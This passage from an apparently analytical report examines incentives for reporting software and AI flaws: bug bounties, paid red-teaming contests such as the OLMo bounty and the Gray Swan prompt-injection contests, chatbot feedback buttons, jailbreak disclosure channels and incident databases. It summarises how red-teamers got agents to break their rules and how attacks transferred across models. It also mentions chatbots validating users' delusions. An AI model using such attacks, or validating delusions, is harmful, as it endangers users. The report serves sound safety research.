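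Curl's experience shows that unpaid reporters can be plentiful when finding a flaw takes little effort. In Ji's terms, AI has reduced the effort of searching and writing so much that even a small non-credit benefit is enough to motivate a report. This doesn't prove that money was unnecessary, because the tools improved at about the same time as the payments stopped. Some reporters are companies with their own reasons to report. The AI developer Anthropic scanned curl's code as part of a program for important free software and delivered 45 findings at once. By mid-November, curl's team had confirmed five as security flaws and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs, according to *Daniel's week* of November 14, 2026.

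Judging reports is now harder to keep up with than finding flaws. The curl team refused all security reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. Since October 26, it has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. In his announcement of the change, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. A model of reporters alone would omit the risk that the people who judge their reports quit first.

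Google's experience in 2026 was less encouraging than curl's. On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in the bounty program for its open-source software (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid. Wang and colleagues had used this program as one of their two comparisons because its rewards were stable. GitHub had already split its bounty into public and private schemes in July after a similar surge (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

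Payment may partly explain why Google got so many bad reports while curl got good ones. Suppose an AI tool can write a report for $1, and each report has a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender expects to gain $4 per report, while the company has to check a hundred on average to find one real flaw. Without the $500, people have a reason to send a report only if they believe in it or want recognition for it. But the two programs also cover different software and may attract different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

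### Paying people to test AI models

AI red-teamers search for flaws on purpose, like professional bug hunters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, and found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prizes to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Four exercises with published figures show how much the terms can differ.

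| Exercise | People | Pay or prizes | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, paper of 2022 | 324 | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | 38,961 attempts |
| OLMo bounty, August 2024 | 495 | $7,400 paid out of $10,000 | 200 reports |
| Gray Swan contest, March and April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successful |
| Gray Swan follow-up, paper of 2026 | 464 | $40,000 | 272,000 attempts, 8,648 successful |

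*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the earliest study and its models are now outdated, but it has the best figures on how people shared the work. Anthropic hired 324 Americans through two freelancing websites and asked them to get a chatbot to say harmful things. About 50 of them made 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, compared with about 28 each for the rest.

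These workers earned about the same for each set of five conversations, and anyone could choose to do another. The work was still concentrated among a small group, as it was on Community Notes and Weibo. A busy core and many brief visitors can therefore appear without diminishing rewards, so the same pattern on a site that awards credits is weak evidence for Ji's argument.

Under flat pay, some workers used templates to produce many nearly identical attempts, which Ganguli and colleagues attribute to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. Paying only for success would also have been hard, because reviewers often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. When three reviewers and one of the researchers rated how successful the attempts were, their agreement was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the ratings were reduced to success or failure, agreement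 was still only 0.49. A red-teamer whose pay depended on one reviewer's opinion would often have lost money because of which reviewer they happened to get.

### The OLMo bounty

At the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, visitors had two days to show that OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not behave as its documentation claimed. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel judged each report by its importance, its evidence and whether it contradicted the documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the flaw was too minor or the report showed one bad answer without showing a wider problem.

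To keep people interested, the judges introduced two payment levels during the first day. An interesting single example earned $50, and evidence of a systematic flaw earned $500. Participants soon found they could mass-produce one common type of example, and at the end of that day the judges stopped paying $50 for it.

The change frustrated a security engineer who had relied on such examples. He kept going after several discussions with the judges, learned to demonstrate systematic flaws, and won two payments of $500 and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. Including smaller payments, he earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues are convinced he would not have kept going without the early $50 payments. That is the organizers' opinion about one man, but it suggests that losing a small reward does less harm if a larger one is within reach and someone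 explains how to earn it.

The bounties averaged about $15 for each of the 495 participants, for up to two days' work. Most participants cannot have come mainly for the money, and many probably tried the exercise because they were already at the conference. The event was too short to show whether they would have continued.

### Large public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, held a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, and the organizers released new tasks in four weekly waves. Prizes depended on how many attempts succeeded, how quickly, and who succeeded first. An AI system judged attempts immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants therefore got feedback, while many casual flaggers are frustrated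 by hearing nothing back.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up, which lasted three weeks and attracted 464 people. Participation fell from almost 2,000, but the prize pool also shrank by about three-quarters, so the fall is not evidence of dropout. In both contests, the pool came to about $86 per participant. With only two contests this could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if people enter until the average prize is no longer worth their time.

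A few people again had a large influence. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of closely related attacks that worked in several situations and against several models. Four of the groups each came from a single participant, and nine people contributed to the fifth. Such a contest could therefore lose some of its most useful results if a handful of skilled participants left, even if hundreds of others remained.

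Figures on repeat participation are harder to find. Counting how many entrants in the first contest also entered the second would be a simple way to measure retention, and would show whether those who won nothing were less likely to return. This would be a fairer test than activity during a contest, because entrants know the contest will end in a few weeks.

### Companies' own safety bounties

Some developers run standing bounties for finding harmful behavior in their models. Longpre and colleagues cite Anthropic's August 2024 announcement that it was expanding its program, and a separate program for generative AI run by a group called ODIN. Few figures exist on how many people take part in such programs, how much they earn and how long they stay, so we can't yet repeat Maillart's analysis for AI models.

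At many companies, researchers can't tell whether a harmful output qualifies for a reward. Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 64% had any channel for reporting security flaws, and 18% explicitly recognized flaws specific to AI. The policies also focused on technical weaknesses, while most publicly recorded AI incidents involved harmful content. Somebody who finds harmful content may therefore spend hours on a report without knowing whether it is eligible. In Ji's model, this uncertainty has the same effect as a lower reward, and it can discourage her before she sends her first report.

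### What participants gained besides money

Participants in the OLMo event submitted reports through Bugcrowd, which gives researchers access to different levels of bounty program based on their record. McGregor and colleagues say the reputation they could build there motivated some participants. This reputation is partly a credit in this report's sense, because it is useful mainly on Bugcrowd, but it can also lead to paid work. That link to income should protect it from the kind of inflation Ji describes, as long as the better programs keep paying.

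Reputation can also lead to a job. Maillart and colleagues say Uber designed its 2016 bounty program partly to find researchers to hire. They warn that this could discourage people who don't expect an offer. It also leads to dropout, because the most successful participants leave once they are hired.

Other participants could see that their work had made a difference. One, whom McGregor and colleagues call the policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges changed the model's documentation during the event to rule out that use. Few casual flaggers see such a quick result. Anthropic's red-teamers generally told the company that they enjoyed the work and felt motivated by the goal of making AI less harmful, though these reports may be too favorable because people often say such things to an employer.

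Benefits of this kind don't necessarily shrink with each report, but they may depend on finding something new. For example, only the first person to show that a model gives bad legal advice changes its documentation.

### Whether a new model brings new flaws

If flaws become scarcer as people find them, each new model might bring a fresh supply, as a major release does in ordinary software. The contests only partly support this.

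During the follow-up contest, successes per attempt stayed roughly constant for every model, with no sign of the decline that Maillart and colleagues found on HackerOne. This is probably mainly because nobody repaired the models during the contest and participants could reuse what had worked. A bounty program that pays only once for each flaw would reject many of these repeats, so the steady success rate doesn't show that the supply of different flaws was unlimited.

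Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against the weakest of the 13 models and 0.5% against the strongest. A participant would therefore need about 12 attempts per success against the weakest model and 200 against the strongest. If developers make their models more robust while paying the same bounty, searchers will earn much less per hour and may leave for the reason Maillart describes.

New models also have some of the old flaws, though a new release may remove many of them. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks on two generations of Google's Gemini models, both since replaced. The attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been in the contest, and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not. Attacks from the earlier contest also worked against models that had not taken part.

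These tests can't show how many flaws are new, because old attacks are poor at revealing weaknesses that only the new model has. A new release may also add abilities, such as operating a computer, that nobody could test before. Gray Swan itself supplied new tasks every week. A company that wants outsiders to keep searching for flaws may do better to add new tasks than to raise the reward for old ones.

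### Protecting red-teamers and judges

People who search for harmful outputs also have to read them. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about this and let them choose topics they could tolerate. It took more care with a second group, who reviewed other people's conversations and so had less control over what they saw. These reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they had an online chat with the researchers and each other. In Ji's model, such measures reduce c_p, the mental cost of reading something harmful.

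Ganguli and colleagues surveyed the reviewers about their feelings and found low levels of distress. Several said the work was fun. But the survey was optional, and its 49 responses came from only 15 people. The researchers meant to send it after every 100 conversations, so anyone who found the work unbearable could have left before answering. The survey is also weak evidence of how the work affects people who do it for years.

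Letting people avoid upsetting topics may also leave gaps in the testing. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects. The workers may have avoided them or not thought of them. A company could pay extra for tests of these topics, but it would be paying people to accept the distress that its other safeguards are meant to prevent.

The people who judge reports need protection too, though for different reasons. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg described the burnout that comes from telling people many times a day that the flaw they reported isn't real. Better reports have not solved the problem, because they take longer to assess, from hours to days each. The OLMo bounty had a team of judges and helpers for 200 reports over two days. A permanent program that received as many reports every week would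 wear out a team of that size. Maillart and colleagues suggest that an overloaded program could temporarily reduce its rewards. That might have helped in 2016, but it would do little for curl, which already pays no rewards.

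## User reports of harmful AI outputs

Red-teamers provoke harmful answers on purpose. Most other people who encounter such answers do so while using a chatbot for something else, and they usually earn no credits for reporting them.

### What the buttons ask and what the user hears back

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each answer. Pressing thumbs-down often opens a form with a few preset complaints and a comment box. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback mechanism. Among the others, every list of preset complaints covered answer quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and not always among the main options. Some products had a "Report" option in a different menu, where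 users who started with the thumbs might never look. The study's sample screenshots date from March 2025, so some of these forms have probably changed.

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what would happen to the feedback or who would see it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe trying Google's feedback tool. Users can label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or report that the AI "Took a harmful action", but they get no acknowledgment and can't track their reports. Google also has a form for unlawful content, but says that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

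OpenAI's form for reporting content takes longer. Longpre and colleagues found that users must fill in six to nine of its 12 to 15 fields and can't report anonymously.

Frik and colleagues mention no product that gave points for feedback, and few products even thanked users properly. OpenAI came closer to a credit scheme with a contest in late 2022. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI invited ChatGPT users to describe risks and harms, and gave winners $500 in credits for its programming interface. These are credits in Ji's sense because they have value only at OpenAI. But that value is fixed in dollars, so it doesn't fall as OpenAI issues more credits, and a single prize can't shrink with each report.

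Some rules encourage companies to offer a report button. In October 2023, Google announced that Android apps that generate content with AI would have to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform after release, though the EU has postponed its rules for such systems until at least December 2027. Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help companies meet this requirement, but there is no official standard for collecting it.

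### How often people respond

Users rarely rate AI responses with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 professional developers who had each sent more than ten requests to a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, they exchanged about 36,000 turns with the assistant but gave only about 200 thumbs ratings, or 0.6% of turns.

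Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of the developers' messages to the assistant. It detected dissatisfaction in about 7% of messages and satisfaction in about 1%. Although its labels matched human judgments only three-quarters of the time, developers clearly complained to the assistant far more often than they pressed a button. Nam and colleagues attribute the rare use of the button to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

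*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4% contained written feedback on an answer. Much of this feedback was as brief as "wrong". The users were talking to the chatbot rather than reporting to the company, so the company would learn of their complaints only if it analyzed the conversations.

Both figures concern the quality of answers. Reports of harm are probably much rarer, because far more answers are unhelpful than dangerous.

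Ji predicts that reviewers will quit, but most chatbot users never start.

### Why people stay silent

Many users don't know they can report anything, or don't recognize the right button. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who had not used any of its feedback features, 35% said they were unaware of them, which was the most common reason. Some participants were recruited because they had given feedback, so the survey can't show how common feedback is. It is also old, but newer work points to the same obstacle.

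Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with one of the site's AI features and report it through a prototype. Those with a complaint about an unhelpful answer easily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some who imagined a problem that seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, looked for another route, such as the menus or telling the chatbot itself, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A flag icon beside the thumbs didn't solve the problem, because some people couldn't tell how it differed from thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs and adding a separate "Report a problem" option to a menu.

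Wording can also make the right option hard to find. Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger rather than harassment or bullying. They also doubted that they could judge whether an answer broke the law or violated someone's privacy. Users who are willing to report an answer may give up at this point.

Explaining what went wrong takes effort too. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is particularly important for harmful answers, because a user who can't check medical advice may not realize there is anything to report. In a second study, 20 people used both ChatGPT and a version with six aids for giving feedback, and gave more and better feedback with the aids.

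A longer form may make a report easier to write. In *WeAudit* (2025), a study in which users looked for harms in generative AI, 31 of 45 participants said the form's structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. But they had agreed to take part in a study, and someone in the middle of another task might close the same form immediately.

Users also have little reason to expect a result. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, only 11% had heard back, although nearly all of those were satisfied with the response. Some of the eBay users doubted that anyone would read what they sent. Users with such doubts, like flaggers on social networks, have little reason to report beyond the satisfaction of objecting.

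People who do write feedback may have motives other than reporting harm. Among the 152 participants, the most common main motive was contributing to the development of AI, and the least common of the motives listed was social or ethical concerns. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback features leads people to focus on performance. The participants were also unusually interested in AI, so the sample may have missed people with other concerns.

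### One witness to each answer

A user alone with a chatbot can't leave the report to somebody else, but she may gain almost nothing from sending it. Flagging a post can get it removed before she or her friends see it again, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer is usually seen only by her, and she has already read it. Her report can help only future users, and only if the developer changes something. To have a reason to report, she therefore needs to care about strangers or enjoy doing her part.

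Although each answer has one witness, the flaw behind it may have many. If a model gives the same dangerous advice to everyone who asks a certain question, any of them can report it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so:

| People who encounter the flaw | Expected reports | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

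Even a very low reporting rate is enough to reveal a common flaw, but a rare one will probably go unreported, however serious it is. The table also assumes that users ignore how common the flaw is. If they suspect that hundreds of others have had the same problem, they can free ride again, and the 1% reporting rate will fall as the group grows.

A single report may not achieve much. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that people expect machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. In their example, telling a spam filter's developer that one unwanted email got through is of little use, but describing an easy way to get any email through is valuable. They accept that some failures are unacceptable even once. For other failures, a developer needs many reports, or one that shows how to reproduce the problem, to know whether anything needs fixing.

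*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling users' reports to evaluate AI systems after deployment. Its open questions include who submits reports and why. This matters because a flaw that mostly harms people who seldom report will look less common in the totals than it is.

The only person who sees a harmful output may be unlikely to report it. Someone who asked for instructions to hurt others won't report a chatbot for giving them, and someone with a delusion may be pleased that the chatbot agrees. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports, in which the harms include death by suicide and the chatbots' behaviors include validating the user's beliefs. Its survey had a separate form for second-hand accounts, on which people could identify themselves as a parent, sibling or romantic partner of the person affected.

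Such relatives can also report harmful outputs, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are no use to them. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that people must prompt ChatGPT themselves before they can give feedback through its interface. A mother who finds a disturbing conversation on her son's phone needs a form that doesn't assume she was the user.

### What credits could change

A company could try to increase reporting by offering credits, but rewarding people for reading ordinary answers until they found a harmful one would be impractical. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a volunteer who read answers only to find violations would spend about 10,005 units of effort on each report, using the effort values from the example of Ji's model, compared with 3 for a user who reads the answers anyway.

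Ordinary users would also report too rarely for a diminishing reward to matter. At the same invented rate, a user who reads 20 answers a day would come across a harmful one about every 16 months. She would need almost 14 years to find ten, even if she recognized and reported them all. Giving less credit for the tenth report than for the first would hardly affect her, and neither would a reward cap of 50.

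Judging by the Google data, few people would reach the later steps of such a schedule, even if ordinary ratings earned credits. The 372 developers gave about 200 ratings in nine weeks, so at most 100 of them can have given two or more, and at least 73% gave one or none. At most 20, or about 5%, can have given ten or more.

A schedule that affects few people can still affect many reports. If 20 developers gave ten ratings each, they supplied every rating. On the invented schedule from the first section, which falls from 10 credits to 2 by the fifth flag, each developer's fifth through tenth ratings, or 60% of the total, would have earned the lowest reward. Community Notes, Weibo and Reddit depend heavily on a small core of contributors, so a company that adopted diminishing credits might lose few reporters but a large part of its reports.

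Credit inflation could reach everyone, but a user who meets a harmful answer once a year is unlikely to follow what credits are worth.

### What happens to researchers who report

Some people outside the companies do find flaws repeatedly, and their complaints go beyond a lack of recognition. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many companies have no official way to report jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They also say that most existing programs impose very broad confidentiality agreements, and that companies grade the severity of reports themselves by unpublished rules. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

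In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a report about a technique that worked on many kinds of harmful request. The report included screenshots of extremely dangerous answers, but xAI sent only an automated reply. The companies do listen to Gleave's organization, which has personal contacts there, but they dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

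Such treatment seems common. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researcher Shayne Longpre says that people usually either email the developer about a flaw and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company.

Researchers can gain recognition by posting their findings, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it. In the bounty programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, researchers may earn money but can't discuss their findings without permission. Bounties may therefore attract people who mainly want money and put off those who want credit or want to warn other companies.

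Anthropic takes the opposite approach in a newer program for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. The program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. If Anthropic published figures on how many people return to each program, we could compare how well recognition and money retain reporters. The comparison would be rough because the programs cover different dangers.

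Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for better reporting channels, and much of their evidence is their own experience. They can't say how many researchers have given up. They quote one commenter who found a bounty interesting but thought signing a confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask", which suggests that some researchers never start.

### One report for many companies

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers to organize the reporting of AI flaws the way the software-security industry does. Reporters would use a standard form. Companies would promise not to sue people who looked for flaws in good faith and followed the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected and, after a delay for repairs, to the public.

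FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. They name three basic problems with existing channels:

- Even experienced researchers have trouble finding the right one.
- The channels ask for different information and classify harms differently.
- Recipients don't normally pass reports on, so the person who found a flaw has to notify every affected company herself.

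Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Only three accept anonymous reports, nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight share reports with other organizations. The number of required fields ranges from four on OpenAI's security form to as many as 20 on the US cybersecurity agency's. The researchers estimate that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

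The FLARE-AI form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on the flaw, but only six are required. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities instead of the usual form, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter can download the finished report or choose who should receive it.

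Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that reporters wanted a simple form while recipients wanted more detail, so the short core of required fields is a compromise. A developer may be unable to reproduce a flaw without knowing which version of the model gave the answer and through which product. If reporters fill in only the required fields, investigators will have to do some of the work that reporters skip.

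Zhu and colleagues wrote that when FLARE-AI launched, the demonstration version sent reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, and that work on delivery was still unfinished. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing wording, but nobody has yet tested whether the system leads people to report more.

In the model, FLARE-AI lowers c_w, the effort of sending a report. It could save a lot of effort for a researcher who wants to warn a dozen companies, but it saves little for a chatbot user who has never heard of it and would have to leave the conversation to use it. It also does not ensure that companies reply.

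### Incident databases

A person who gets no reply can also turn to a public database. The AI Incident Database collects incidents reported in the news. It accepts anonymous reports and requires submitters to fill in seven fields. Independent researchers developed a similar collection called AIAAIC, and the AI Vulnerability Database takes cases from users.

A report to such a database can't fix a model directly, but it can make a problem public, which a private form does not. The AI Incident Database may be less suited to users whose harm never reached the news.

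Someone has to check submissions, combine reports of the same event and classify the harm. Volunteers who do this resemble standing moderators, so workload and conflict are more likely than shrinking credits to drive them away. The workload is growing. The OECD counted about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. Volunteers trying to keep up by hand would have needed about 25 times as much time.

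### Whose reports come first

When there are more reports than people can handle, the order in which they are processed may affect who keeps reporting. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) explored this in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, using a computer simulation of a supervisory body, such as a regulator, that receives reports from ordinary users, crowdsourced projects and experts. The table shows the assumed number of reports and the average workload implied by the paper's formulas, in arbitrary units.

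| Source | Reports per month | Average work per report | Work per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 25 | 5.1 | 127 |
| Crowdsourced projects | 12 | 8.8 | 106 |
| Experts | 5 | 25.7 | 128 |

The supervisor can do only half of this work, about 181 units a month. If it handled every expert report first, the remaining 53 units would cover about ten of the 25 reports from users and none of those from crowdsourced projects.

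Cebrian and colleagues gave each report a priority that rises with the damage the flaw could do and how easily people could encounter it. They assumed that experts find the most damaging flaws. They ran the simulation 100 times under each of four policies for choosing reports, with each run covering 15 simulated months. The reports the supervisor processed had an average potential damage of 559 when it chose by priority, 458 when it also tried to cover different types of risk, 205 when it chose at random, and 181 when it took reports in order of arrival.

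In a further step, reporters respond to how they are treated. Each group has an incentive to report, which changes every month:

new incentive = old incentive × (1 + γ × (π − β))

Here π is the share of the group's reports that the supervisor processes, β is the share the group expects, and γ is how strongly the group reacts. The incentive stays between 0.5 and 1.5. In the simulation, the experts' incentive rose, while the incentives of ordinary users and crowdsourced projects fell. Problems that the supervisor neglected, such as poor user experience and weak content moderation, became more common again.

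The lower limit of 0.5 on users' incentive makes complete dropout impossible. Suppose users expect the supervisor to process half of their reports, but it processes 30%, and γ is 0.5. Their incentive falls by 10% a month and reaches the limit in the seventh month. If the number of reports is proportional to the incentive, 25 reports a month become 12.5 and stay there. Without the limit, only about two a month would remain after two years. Cebrian and colleagues chose the limit to keep incentives from becoming discouraging, so the simulation can't test whether neglected users would quit.

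They also applied the priority rules to about 152,000 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, to test which cases the supervisor would handle first. They could not test how reporters react, because nobody had reported these conversations.

It is doubtful that ordinary users would report less when the supervisor processes a smaller share of their group's reports. They would have to know that share, but most never learn what happened to their own reports. Someone who would report just once in her life could be deterred only if she had already heard from others that reporting is pointless.

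Researchers are more likely to react this way because they report repeatedly and compare experiences. In the simulation, they get the most attention and become more motivated to report, but Barton-Cooper got an automated reply. If companies answer most expert reports that way, the same formula predicts experts will report less.
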